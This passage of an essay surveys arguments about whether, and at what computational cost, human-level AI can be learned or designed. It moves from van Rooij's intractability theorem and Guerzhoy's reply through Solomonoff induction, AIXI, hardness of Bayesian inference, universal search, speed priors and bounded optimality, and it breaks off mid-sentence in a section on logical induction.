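Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Natural images have a layered structure, and a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. The theorem limits D to distributions that a fast program can sample from, but Guerzhoy points out that no human population would produce many of these.

Guerzhoy applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show what is wrong with the argument. Replacing human behaviour with ImageNet labels leaves the mathematics unchanged, so the proof would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Yet researchers trained a neural network to do it well in 2012. Either the formal problem does not capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, or the proof has a flaw, or the network succeeded at an intractable task. Guerzhoy treats the last as a remote possibility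 for ImageNet. But the same proof would also show that it is intractable to learn to tell images with an average brightness below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255, from brighter ones, which is certainly easy.

Van Rooij and colleagues distinguish open-ended capacities, such as perception and reasoning, from narrow tasks when they discuss what their theorem implies. They might therefore answer that the theorem is not about ImageNet, which has a fixed set of labels. But their proof does not use this distinction, since Perfect-vs-Chance has only two possible labels and the brightness task works for images of any size.

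Guerzhoy sees two ways to try to repair the proof. One is to define the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that learning it is hard, which nobody has done. The other is to find some part of human behaviour that is hard to learn, perhaps because people can follow any algorithm, including a cipher. But people's working memory is small, so they use pen and paper for long calculations, and seeing the intermediate steps may make the learning much easier. The data may also include a program for the algorithm, which the learner could use instead of inferring the algorithm from inputs and outputs. If a person encrypts messages with a secret key that the learner never sees, the learner cannot predict the result, but Guerzhoy does not consider this an interesting failure. A human-like machine could encrypt messages with its own key, as another person would, without having to predict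 that result.

A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner favour some patterns over others. No learner is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but a good one exists for any particular computable function. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, learn images easily because their design suits the way images are built from nearby pixels. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find equally suitable biases for general intelligence, but no theorem shows that they do not exist.

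Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm behaves like a person. A learning method that ignores its data and prints that algorithm would be fast, and it would always succeed if K is large enough. This method exists, although nobody knows how to write it, so the formal problem has a fast solution for the single distribution of human behaviour. A theorem of this kind can only limit methods that have to work for a whole family of distributions. The hard question is how anyone would find the right method for people.

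A child's brain is a less artificial example. If cognition is computation, a growing brain is a learning method that acquires human behaviour in about twenty years. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including a simulation of a growing brain, although unlike a child she cannot experiment or ask questions.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable, but he objects to their lower bound. He argues that they made the engineer's problem easier by giving her perfect data and setting a low standard for success, but may have made it harder by requiring her method to work on arbitrary distributions. This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about human-like AI, though the theorem may still be correct for arbitrary distributions.

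### The restatement of 2026 and what AI systems can test

In June 2026, van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim more strongly in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. They add that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, easily show that current systems are decoys, but they concede in a footnote that AI systems may predict or mimic human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks". The preprint does not cite Guerzhoy, and van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to him elsewhere.

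This concession is hard to reconcile with the formula. Suppose typed questions make up one in a thousand of the situations people face. A system that gives a human-like reply to half of them, and behaves at random elsewhere, beats chance by about one in 2,000. If that advantage does not shrink quickly as situations get longer, it is more than the formula requires. Success on a few narrow tasks would then satisfy the formula, provided those tasks make up a steady share of human life.

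Random guessing is also very easy to beat. By the estimate Block used, there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Such a sentence has about 120 characters, and 27 symbols (the letters and a space) can form about 10¹⁷² strings of that length. A random string is therefore a grammatical sentence with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴², while a modern language model's replies are nearly always grammatical, and many are ones a person might give. In situations of this size, current systems pass the theorem's test by an enormous margin.

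But no result at a particular size can refute a claim about what happens as n grows without limit. *Tool Building as a Path to “Superintelligence”* (2026) comes closer to testing what happens as problems grow. Language models reconstructed a circuit step by step, which required combining new data with the results of earlier steps. A perfect checker kept them from following wrong paths. As the chain grew longer, smaller models became much worse at finding the next step, while the best models kept a high success rate when they could use tools. So a decline in one group of models is poor evidence of a limit on all of them. The experiment still covers only a finite range of lengths, and the checker removes part of the difficulty.

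Failures would not confirm the theorem either. An AI might fail a strict test of human-likeness because today's methods are poor, even if a better method could easily learn the task. Van Rooij and Guest support their view with language comprehension tests published in 2024, which cannot show what later systems do, let alone what all possible systems could do. Van Rooij and colleagues also advise anyone who finds an AI very human-like to test it more critically. That is sensible advice for a psychologist, but if people treat every success as a sign of a weak test, no result could count against applying the theorem to AI.

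The formula also measures only whether a machine behaves as people might. Proving theorems or playing chess beyond any person's ability might not raise a machine's score. Even a sound version of the theorem would show only a limit on imitating people, and would leave open whether learning could produce a general intelligence that behaves differently.

### The conjecture that designing an intelligence takes exponential time

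A LessWrong member writing as Squark makes a more cautious claim in *Computation complexity of AGI design*. Squark treats designing an AGI as a search through all possible programs for one that scores highly on a measure of intelligence. Squark conjectures that this search takes time exponential in the length of the program, even though the program itself would be efficient.

Squark prefers to measure difficulty by Levin-Kolmogorov complexity. This is the lowest value, among all programs that print the AGI's code, of the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. If the complexity is 100, a search that runs all programs in a suitable order needs up to about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰, and if it is 1,000, the search needs up to about 10³⁰¹.

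Squark's argument for the conjecture rests on analogies. Complexity theory often rules out methods that look too good to be true, such as a fast solution to one problem that would solve every problem in a large class. An AGI seems too good to be true in the same way, because people could give it any problem. Squark also notes that the simplest time-limited version of Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction, has to try exponentially many programs. Squark calls the argument handwaving, but thinks it gives the conjecture a significant probability.

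Commenters objected that people are generally intelligent without being able to solve every problem, so an AGI at the human level need not be able to either. Squark replied that intelligence comes in degrees, and that the computation needed to produce a program grows very fast with its intelligence. Another commenter pointed out that many NP-hard problems have approximate solutions that are easy to find, and that nobody needs the most intelligent program of a given length. Squark mostly agreed, but would still take NP-hardness as some evidence that design is infeasible. Squark also conceded that the computation needed could be exponential in general and still feasible at the human level.

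High complexity also makes a target hard to find only when the search is blind. Suppose the target is a particular 100-bit string. If the score stays at zero until every bit is right, finding the string takes up to 10³⁰ guesses. But if each correct bit improves the score, it takes only about 100 guesses to change the bits one at a time and keep the improvements. A cipher's key is hard to find because a nearly correct key looks no better than a random one, and a hidden parity is hard to find for much the same reason. Intelligence does not seem to be like this, since an animal or a machine that reasons slightly better can usually do slightly more.

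### How evolution found intelligence

Squark also has to explain how evolution, which is itself a search with limited resources, found intelligence if it is so hard to find. Squark's answer is an observer selection effect. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain anyone to ask the question. People would therefore find that evolution had succeeded on their planet whether success was common or almost impossible.

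This is a good reason not to treat human existence by itself as proof that intelligence is easy to find. But the explanation also implies that if intelligence required several very unlikely steps, they should be spread roughly evenly over the time available for it to appear. That time is limited, since Squark says Earth will have trees for about 0.6 billion more years and oceans for 1.1 billion. An even spread seems to conflict with putting such a step between chimpanzees and humans, only a few million years ago.

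To remove the conflict, Squark divides intelligence into an easy part that ordinary selection can improve and a hard part that appeared by luck. In this account, our ancestors had a crude substitute for the hard part. Once the hard part itself appeared, selection quickly adapted the easy part to it, which would explain why so much changed in a short time. It would be a suspicious coincidence if some important preparation for intelligence had evolved just before the lucky step. Squark's best candidate for such a preparation is hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago, early enough in Squark's view to avoid the coincidence.

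Commenters raised a good objection that dolphins, octopuses and some birds are clearly intelligent although they are not closely related to humans, so much of intelligence seems to have evolved more than once. The selection effect does not explain this as easily, because human observers could exist without clever octopuses. Any extremely unlikely step would then have to lie in the fairly narrow gap between these animals and people. Another commenter made a good case for doubting that crossing this gap was the hard part. Computers of the time could play chess and schedule logistics, which chimpanzees cannot do, but could not see or move as well as a wolf, so the abilities that evolved earlier looked harder to reproduce.

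A separate objection was that a few tens of thousands of genes reliably produce a thinking brain in one child after another. Luck may explain how these genes first arose, but not how they build a brain, and researchers could study and copy that process. Squark also expected people to build on the brain rather than design an intelligence from scratch. After reading a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on the same problem, Squark called the post's treatment of observer selection "unforgivably oversimplified" but still expected a better analysis to support the main conclusion.

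In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution to argue against the claim that producing human-level language is intractable. The Earth, a physical system, produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable assuming P differs from NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P differs from NP, as some computer scientists already do.

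But evolution may have needed neither a miracle nor a fast method for NP-hard problems. It solved one problem of a fixed size, and a particular case of an NP-hard problem can be easy because of its structure, as Guerzhoy himself pointed out in his reply to van Rooij and colleagues. Evolution may have succeeded because partly intelligent animals survived more often.

Squark considers designing an AI from scratch and copying the brain, but not training a language model on human writing. Llama 3 70B is a program of about 1.1 × 10¹² bits. Training it took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each of about 15 trillion training tokens. Listing every 100-bit program would take more than 10³⁰ operations. The model is not a clean counterexample to Squark's conjecture, because its training data came from people and contain much of what evolution and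 human culture had already found. But an engineer who can use those data does not have to repeat the search that produced them, so even a proof of the conjecture would not give a minimum amount of computation for building AI this way.

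## Bayesian ideals of intelligence and the cost of computing them

Using human writing spares an engineer from repeating much of evolution's search, but a learner still has to work out what that writing is evidence for. Bayesian probability theory defines the best answer the evidence allows, but doesn't account for the computation needed to find it. The LessWrong commenter complained about this omission in 2010.

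### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E has arrived:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if H is true, and P(E) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a bag holds 99 fair coins and one coin with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses ten heads in a row. The two-headed coin always does this, and a fair coin does it one time in 1,024. The probability of ten heads, P(E), is therefore 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/1,024, or about 0.011, and the probability that the coin is two-headed rises from 1 per cent to 91 per cent. To predict the next toss, a Bayesian averages over both hypotheses, which gives heads a probability of 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 96 per cent.

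With two hypotheses, this takes a handful of operations. The bag also supplies the prior, but most problems do not come with a bag.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. His hypotheses are all the programs that might be producing the data, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The prior probability that the data start with the string x is

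M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output starts with x

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. This is also the probability that a computer would begin by printing x if coin tosses chose its program. After x, the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Suppose the data are 0101010101 and only two programs fit them. A 20-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 30-bit program prints these ten digits and then only ones. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the next bit is 0 with about 99.9 per cent probability.

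Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the standard proof that this method works. Ignoring constants, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose the data really come from a program of s bits, which may toss coins of its own. Let μ(x) be the probability that it begins by printing x. A random program starts with those s bits with a probability of 2^(−s), and its remaining bits can serve as the coin tosses. So M(x) is at least 2^(−s) × μ(x).
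2. Charge a predictor log₂(1/p) bits each time it gave probability p to the bit that came. Over the whole string x, Solomonoff's method pays log₂(μ(x)/M(x)) bits more than someone who knows the true program. By step 1, this is at most s bits.
3. The limit of s bits is the same for a thousand predictions or a billion, so the average loss per prediction shrinks towards zero.

If the true program has 1,000 bits, the method loses about 1,000 bits in total. Over a million predictions, this is 0.001 bits each, so its probabilities differ from the true ones by less than 2 percentage points on average. Solomonoff's own 1978 theorem, presented in *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), covers every source whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

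No algorithm can compute M, however, because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a trillion steps will ever print the next bit of x. Running every program for longer gives totals that rise towards M(x), but never shows how close they are. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) note in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* that Solomonoff saw this problem and suggested counting only programs that finish within a time limit.

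### AIXI

Solomonoff's method predicts but does not act. Around 2000, Marcus Hutter combined it with planning to define AIXI. At step k, AIXI takes the action a_k that gives the largest value of

Σ_{e_k} max_{a_(k+1)} Σ_{e_(k+1)} ... max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} [(r_k + ... + r_m) × Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))]

- a_i is the agent's action at step i, and m is the last step it plans for.
- e_i is what the agent perceives at step i, which includes a reward r_i.
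- q is any program that would produce the perceptions e_1 to e_m in response to the actions a_1 to a_m.

The calculation starts at the right, where the last sum gives each possible future its Solomonoff weight. The bracket multiplies that weight by the reward the agent would collect. AIXI then works back from step m to the present, summing over everything it might perceive and choosing the best action at each step.

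The formula contains the same kind of sum over programs as M, so nobody can compute it either. Planning requires further computation. With two possible actions and two possible perceptions at each step, there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible futures over 50 steps, far too many to go through one by one even if all the weights were known. Computable variants such as AIXItl, which limit the length and running time of the programs, still take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the permitted length.

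### The case for an ideal that nobody can compute

Defenders of these formalisms offer them as ideals rather than designs. Genewein and colleagues, whose group includes Hutter and Legg, treat this kind of agent as the end point of a scale of machine intelligence and use it as a formal basis for discussing systems that fall short of it.

On this view, the ideal defines what a practical method approximates. Engineers train language models to minimize log₂(1/p), the same loss that appears in the proof above, so one can regard a language model as a fast, rough substitute for Solomonoff's predictor and ask how many more bits of loss it incurs. The question is clear, but nobody can answer it exactly without computing M.

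The theory also limits what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. Hirahara and Nanashima show that, even with unlimited computing time, a learner that must be able to predict every source with an s-bit program to within ε of the true probabilities needs a number of observations at least proportional to s/ε². For s = 1,000 and ε = 0.02, this is about 2.5 million, ignoring constants. Because a learner has to read its data, the bound also applies to the number of operations it needs. But the bound covers only learners that must be ready for every such source, and a learner whose inductive bias suits the actual source may need far less data.

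The convergence guarantee is perhaps the most impressive part of the case, since it holds for a learner that initially assumes only that some program produces the source. The guarantee is much weaker for AIXI, because an agent may never observe the result of an action it hasn't tried, whereas a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice of programming language, which affects the weights, can make AIXI stick to a mediocre routine because it expects disaster from any departure.

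### The cost of exact and approximate inference

Critics object that defining the right answer does not explain how a brain or a computer could find it. This difficulty arises even in problems much simpler than those that involve infinitely many programs.

Suppose a doctor wants to reason about n yes-or-no variables, such as diseases and symptoms. The most direct method is a joint table, which lists the probability of every combination. The table has 2ⁿ entries, which is about a billion for 30 variables and about 10³⁰ for 100. If the doctor has observed 10 of the 100 variables, finding the probability of a disease means adding up the 2⁹⁰ entries that agree with the observations. At 10¹⁸ additions per second, this would take about 40 years.

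Bayesian networks solve the storage problem by recording which variables directly influence which others, so each variable needs only a small table. If no variable depends directly on more than three others, each table needs at most eight numbers, and 800 numbers are enough for all 100 variables.

Calculating with the network can still be very slow. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, because a network can represent any 3-SAT formula. The network has a fair coin toss for each variable, a node for each clause that is true when the coin tosses satisfy that clause, and a chain of nodes that checks whether all the clauses are true. The probability that the last node is true equals the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. A fast method of calculating this probability could therefore be used to decide quickly whether the formula has a solution.

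Approximate answers would be good enough for most purposes, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is also NP-hard in general, even if conditional probabilities only have to be right to within some fixed margin below 0.5. Suppose a fast method could do this, and it estimated the probability that the formula's first variable is true, given that the last node is true. If every solution makes the variable true, the estimate must be above 0.5, and if no solution does, it must be below 0.5. Otherwise, some solutions make the variable true and others make it false, so either value works. Setting the variable to true if the estimate is above 0.5 and false if not, then doing the same with each remaining variable in turn, therefore finds a solution if the formula has one.

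The simplest approximate method is to simulate the network many times and keep the runs that match the evidence. This is practical if the evidence has a probability of one in 1,000, because the program keeps about one run in 1,000. But if the evidence is that a 100-variable formula with a single solution is true, the program keeps about one run in 10³⁰.

Some cognitive scientists had responded to the objection that Bayesian inference is intractable by proposing that the brain only approximates it. In 2011, Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that this does not meet the objection, because approximating these computations is in general as intractable as doing them exactly. They did not deny that brains might use approximation, but they wanted theorists to identify restrictions on the inputs and prove that these make the computation fast.

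Many real problems have structure that makes inference easier. If 100 variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a program can do exact inference one variable at a time, in a few hundred operations. More generally, the time needed for exact inference grows exponentially only with the network's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. For 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 10, exact inference takes roughly 100 × 2¹¹, or 200,000, operations. Mobile phones use approximate Bayesian inference to correct transmission errors in networks with thousands of variables and many loops. The codes they use belong to a broad family for which decoding is NP-hard, but engineers chose codes on which the approximation works well.

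No engineer chose the problems that people face, so something else must explain why brains are suited to them. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) examine three theories that use evolution to explain why all of a mind's computations are tractable. For each theory, they prove that finding a suitable mind is itself an intractable problem. This is a fair objection to the view that citing evolution completes the explanation. But the proofs concern arbitrary sets of situations, while brains evolved only in those found on Earth.

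Rich and colleagues accept that a theory can describe what a mind computes without describing how, as long as some tractable algorithm could compute it. If P differs from NP, unrestricted Bayesian inference fails this test, and so does choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which they also describe as intractable. Neither can then be a literal description of what people compute in every situation. Both can still serve as standards for judging people's answers, and many defenders need them only for that purpose.

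### Prediction and cryptography

NP-hardness concerns the hardest networks, which may be rare. Cryptography provides results about typical cases.

A cipher that gives yes-or-no answers using a secret 128-bit key shows how far a fast method can fall short of the Bayesian ideal. After seeing 140 answers, a Bayesian with unlimited computing power could nearly always identify the key and so predict every later answer correctly. If the answers are pseudorandom, as they can be if one-way functions exist, every fast predictor is right only about half the time.

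If one-way functions exist, no efficient learner can predict every efficiently generated source, even with many observations and a generous margin of error. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) extends this result to quantum computers. Its proof assumes that one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions, exist.

The converse is more surprising. In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin connected one-way functions with a task called universal extrapolation. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) defines the task in terms of a fast program that uses random bits. Given the program's output, the solver has to produce random bits that could have led to it, with approximately the right probabilities. Apart from technical conditions on input lengths, this is possible exactly when one-way functions do not exist. A predictor could use it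 as follows:

1. Take a process that picks a program at random, runs it for t steps and prints the start of its output. This is a version of Solomonoff's prior with a time limit.
2. Given the data so far, run the process backwards to find a random program that fits them. Programs come up in proportion to their weights, as Bayes' rule requires.
3. Run that program forwards and see what it prints next.

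Impagliazzo and Levin suggested that efficient prediction of this kind was possible but gave no details. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) worked them out in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. They consider a source whose secret starting state is s bits chosen by an efficient random process. The source produces a sequence of observations and may change its state after each one. The learner does not know how the source works, and tries to match the probabilities that someone who knew the secret would give to the next observation. Hirahara and Nanashima prove that an efficient learner can do this to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, after about s/(ε²δ) observations, if and only if there are no infinitely-often one-way functions. These are functions that are hard to reverse at infinitely many input lengths, though not necessarily at every length.

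The probability of success is an average over the possible secrets. For some secrets, the running time can grow exponentially with the computational depth of the data. This depth is roughly how many bits longer the data's shortest fast description is than their shortest description of any kind. Efficient processes rarely produce deep data. If t is the time limit, the probability that the depth exceeds log₂ t by more than k bits is at most about 2^(−k).

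Predicting every efficient source, not only typical ones, may be harder. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) prove that this would also be possible if a fast method could estimate the length of the shortest fast program for any string. Such a method would exist if P equalled NP, or even if NP problems were only easy on average. But *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) shows that one-way functions exist exactly when computing this length is at least mildly hard on average, meaning that every fast method fails on a small but not negligible share of strings.

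How much computation Bayesian prediction requires is an unsolved problem in complexity theory. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist. If they do, no fast predictor can come close to the Bayesian ideal on every efficiently generated source. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this limit would be consistent with the success of machine learning, because nobody has shown that practical systems can learn arbitrary circuits or break standard codes.

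Hirahara and Nanashima also prove, without relying on any unproved assumption, that a family of predictors, each running in polynomial time, can predict the next bit to any fixed accuracy on every source for which some fast predictor can do so. Each predictor divides the data into short blocks. It gives random programs everything before the current block as input, runs them for a limited time, keeps one whose output agrees with the current block so far, and predicts the next bit of that program's output. The method succeeds on exactly those sources whose blocks have short enough descriptions, on average, given the earlier data. For these sources, fast prediction and fast compression are equivalent.

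Such a predictor may be too slow to use, as they acknowledge. Suppose 20 bits of the current block have already appeared. A random program matches them with a probability of at least about one in a million times a constant that depends on the programming language. If the instruction to print a given string takes 30 bits, that constant could be as small as one in a billion, and the predictor might need about 10¹⁵ attempts to predict a single bit.

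### How far the 2010 complaint was right

The secret key example supports the commenter's complaint. Bayesian theory shows that 140 bits of evidence are enough to identify the key, but it doesn't show how many operations that takes. Work on priors could not have produced the Y in "Y bit operations per second". Complexity theory was the right subject for the forum's argument about the brain's efficiency.

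But complexity theory measures how many operations a stated task needs. It does not determine which conclusions the evidence justifies. In learning and prediction, Bayesian theory often defines the task. Cooper's theorem is about the computation needed to apply Bayes' rule, and Hirahara and Nanashima built their results on Solomonoff's theory. The commenter was therefore wrong to treat the two subjects as competitors.

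The commenter also expected too much from complexity theory. Its strongest results about Bayesian prediction concern predictors that must work for every efficient source, and most of these results depend on whether one-way functions exist. They do not give a figure for required computation close to the brain's, or any figure for the kinds of prediction that people make.

The Bayesian ideal does not support the commenter's opponents either, because AIXI's advantage over the brain is poor evidence of how much better a practical program could be. AIXI would outperform any person by an enormous margin, but if one-way functions exist, part of that margin comes from feats that no machine with realistic computing resources could match, such as breaking ciphers from a few hundred bits of output.

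## Theories of intelligence that build in a limit on computing

AIXI can break ciphers because its definition allows it unlimited computing. Several theories are meant to correct this by accounting for the computing an agent uses from the start. If one of them established the best performance possible on a given machine, it could also give the figure the 2010 commenter expected, the size of the smallest machine that thinks as well as a person.

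### Universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin found a single method for solving every problem whose solutions are quick to check. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that the method runs all possible programs side by side, gives each ℓ-bit program a 2^(−ℓ) share of the time, and checks whatever the programs print. If some ℓ-bit program would find and check a solution in t steps, Levin's search finds one within about 2^ℓ × t steps.

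For any particular program, 2^ℓ stays the same however large the problem gets, so Levin's search is as fast as the best method, apart from a constant factor. If P equals NP, then even without knowing a fast method, anyone can already write a short program that takes polynomial time to find a selection of numbers with a given total, whenever one exists.

Hutter extended the idea to problems whose answers are hard to check. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time going through all possible proofs to find programs that provably solve the problem within some time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the given input, and the rest running the program with the lowest limit so far. On large enough inputs, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest such program, provided the time limit is quick to calculate. But it also takes a fixed number of extra steps, which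 exceeds 10³⁰⁰ if the shortest suitable proof has 1,000 bits. Hutter warns that the usual notation for growth rates leaves out constants like this one.

These theorems compare a method with the best program but don't establish how fast the best program is. Hutter gives the example of multiplying n × n matrices. If a method existed that took about n² log n steps, his algorithm would automatically benefit from it, but the theorem doesn't establish whether one exists. The lower bound that OpenAI claimed in 2026, which relied on a separate argument about matrix multiplication, would rule out such a method for large matrices.

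Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no best program, because every algorithm for them has a much faster alternative. The commenter's picture of software approaching a theoretical optimum therefore does not hold for every problem. Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only programs with proofs. Blum's problems are artificial, however, and a smallest circuit always exists for inputs of one fixed size, so a minimum for human-sized tasks still makes sense.

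### AIXItl

Hutter's time-limited agent dates from *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). A later account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets out the version called AIXItl, which considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per action. It works as follows:

1. Go through all possible proofs up to a chosen length, and keep every program that provably never overstates the reward it can expect.
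2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, run every remaining program for up to t steps. Each one proposes an action and claims an expected reward.
4. Take the action with the highest claim.

Without the proofs, AIXItl could select a useless program that output an enormous reward estimate. Hutter proves that AIXItl can justify reward estimates at least as high as those of any program within the limits that has such a proof. AIXItl takes on the order of t × 2^l steps per action, after an even longer initial search for proofs.

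For l = 100, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. If each may take a million steps, one action can need 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, or about 40 billion years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. A 100-bit program is only about twelve characters of code. For programs as long as Llama 3 70B, which has 1.1 × 10¹² bits, the factor 2^l has more than 300 billion digits. Hutter calls the factor "unreasonably large". AIXItl is still asymptotically optimal because this factor does not grow with the number of actions.

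AIXItl has a very short program. Its length grows only with the logarithms of l, t and the permitted proof length, so a few thousand bits might be enough to match a far longer program. This is another reason a large lower bound on program length needs a time limit. AIXItl still needs the minimum storage for facts, since it must learn them from experience and keep them in working memory. Its guarantee excludes programs that act well but cannot prove what their actions are worth, and nobody has such a proof for a brain or a language model.

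### Speed priors

Solomonoff's prior weights programs by length alone. A short program that runs for a trillion years therefore counts for more than a slightly longer one that finishes in a second. In 2002, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which also gives less weight to slow programs. In a variant that Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced, a program of ℓ bits that prints the data in t steps has a weight of

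2^(−ℓ) / t

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the data in a billion steps and a 30-bit program does it in 1,000. If programs are weighted by length alone, the first has 1,024 times the weight of the second. With the penalty for time, the second has nearly 1,000 times the weight of the first.

Filan and colleagues prove that their prior learns to predict every source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time. But their method of computing the prior takes doubly exponential time, which grows roughly like 2^(2ⁿ) for n bits of data, or about 10³⁰⁸ for 10 bits. The method still takes exponential time on sequences that a program can print in polynomial time.

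They also prove that no method can compute their prior in polynomial time. If one could, diagonalisation of the kind Legg used would give a fast program whose output the prior never learned, which would contradict the guarantee that the prior learns that output.

### Bounded optimality

The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), started from the machine instead of an ideal. They objected that a chess program can be perfectly rational in principle and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. Having the program work out which calculations are worth doing is only a partial remedy, because that takes time as well. They therefore looked for the best whole program:

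p_opt = the program p in L_M that maximises V(p, M, E)

- M is the machine, and L_M is the set of programs it can run.
- E is a set of environments, each with a probability.
- V(p, M, E) is the expected value of what happens when M runs p in those environments, including any loss from acting late.

A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them has the best expected score in tournament chess on that computer, so a bounded-optimal program exists, but the definition of bounded optimality doesn't help anyone find it.

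Russell and Subramanian found the optimal program for a simulated mail-sorting machine. The machine has to read the postcode on each letter before the next one arrives, and it cannot predict when that will be. It can run several neural networks in turn, and when time runs out it uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. A quick network takes 1 second and is right 60 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 4 seconds and is right 90 per cent of the time. Either network alone sorts 54 per cent of letters correctly, because some letters arrive before it finishes. Running the quick one and then the slow one sorts 69 per cent correctly.

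Their simulation had 40 networks to choose from, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run. A network that ran for t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.9t). At the best speed, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 per cent better than the best single network on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

Bounded optimality comes closer than the other theories to defining the quantity in the 2010 dispute. It would define it as the size of the smallest machine whose best program reaches a chosen score in the environments that people face. The mail sorter example has such a minimum. Reading 99 per cent of postcodes correctly takes at least 6 seconds, because the 5-second network falls just short. But this figure depends on the assumed list of networks, and a better network could reduce it.

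The strict definition is too demanding for most proofs, so Russell and Subramanian added an asymptotic version. A program p qualifies if there are constants k and n₀ such that, for every rival program p′ and every n above n₀,

V*(p, kM, n) ≥ V*(p′, M, n)

Here V* is the program's worst result in environments of complexity n, and kM is the same machine running k times faster. So p needs only a fixed increase in speed to do as well as any rival.

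This version lets a designer build programs for unknown deadlines. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and runs them in order. On a machine four times faster, this sequence always has an answer at least as good as the one a program designed for the actual deadline would give. One factor of two covers the time spent on the earlier programs, and the other covers deadlines that fall between two powers of two.

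Like a complexity class, however, this version ignores constant factors, and k is the very number in dispute in the 2010 argument.

### Resource-rational models of thought

Cognitive scientists have applied a similar idea to people. In resource-rational models, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths did much to develop, the mind uses whichever available strategy has the highest expected benefit after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. Some apparent errors are sensible in these models because avoiding them would take more time and effort than the better answer would justify.

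For example, suppose a person makes many choices between two options. The first option is right with probability p, which varies between choices and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who could calculate p would be right 75 per cent of the time. Someone who can only imagine outcomes, picturing each option as the right one with the probability that it is, would be right 67 per cent of the time after imagining one outcome and 70 per cent after three. If acting on a choice takes ten times as long as imagining an outcome, imagining just one gives the most correct choices per hour. Edward Vul and colleagues made this argument in 2014 to explain why people often seem to decide after very little thought.

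This is a good explanation of how a limited mind can do well, but it doesn't give a minimum amount of computing. The researcher chooses the list of strategies and how much computing to assign to each. A close match with behaviour is evidence that people choose well from that list, but it doesn't show whether a different brain or machine could use a strategy that needs much less computing. The intractability proofs of Rich and colleagues also apply to resource rationality.

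### Logical induction

Bayesian probability theory normally assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. For example, an ideal Bayesian has to give each possible value of the trillionth digit of π a probability of 0 or 1, because the digit can be calculated. Someone who has not done the calculation would sensibly give each value 10 per cent.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day while a separate process keeps proving statements. It satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited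 profits while risking only a limited loss, counting possible losses in every outcome that the proofs so far have not ruled out.

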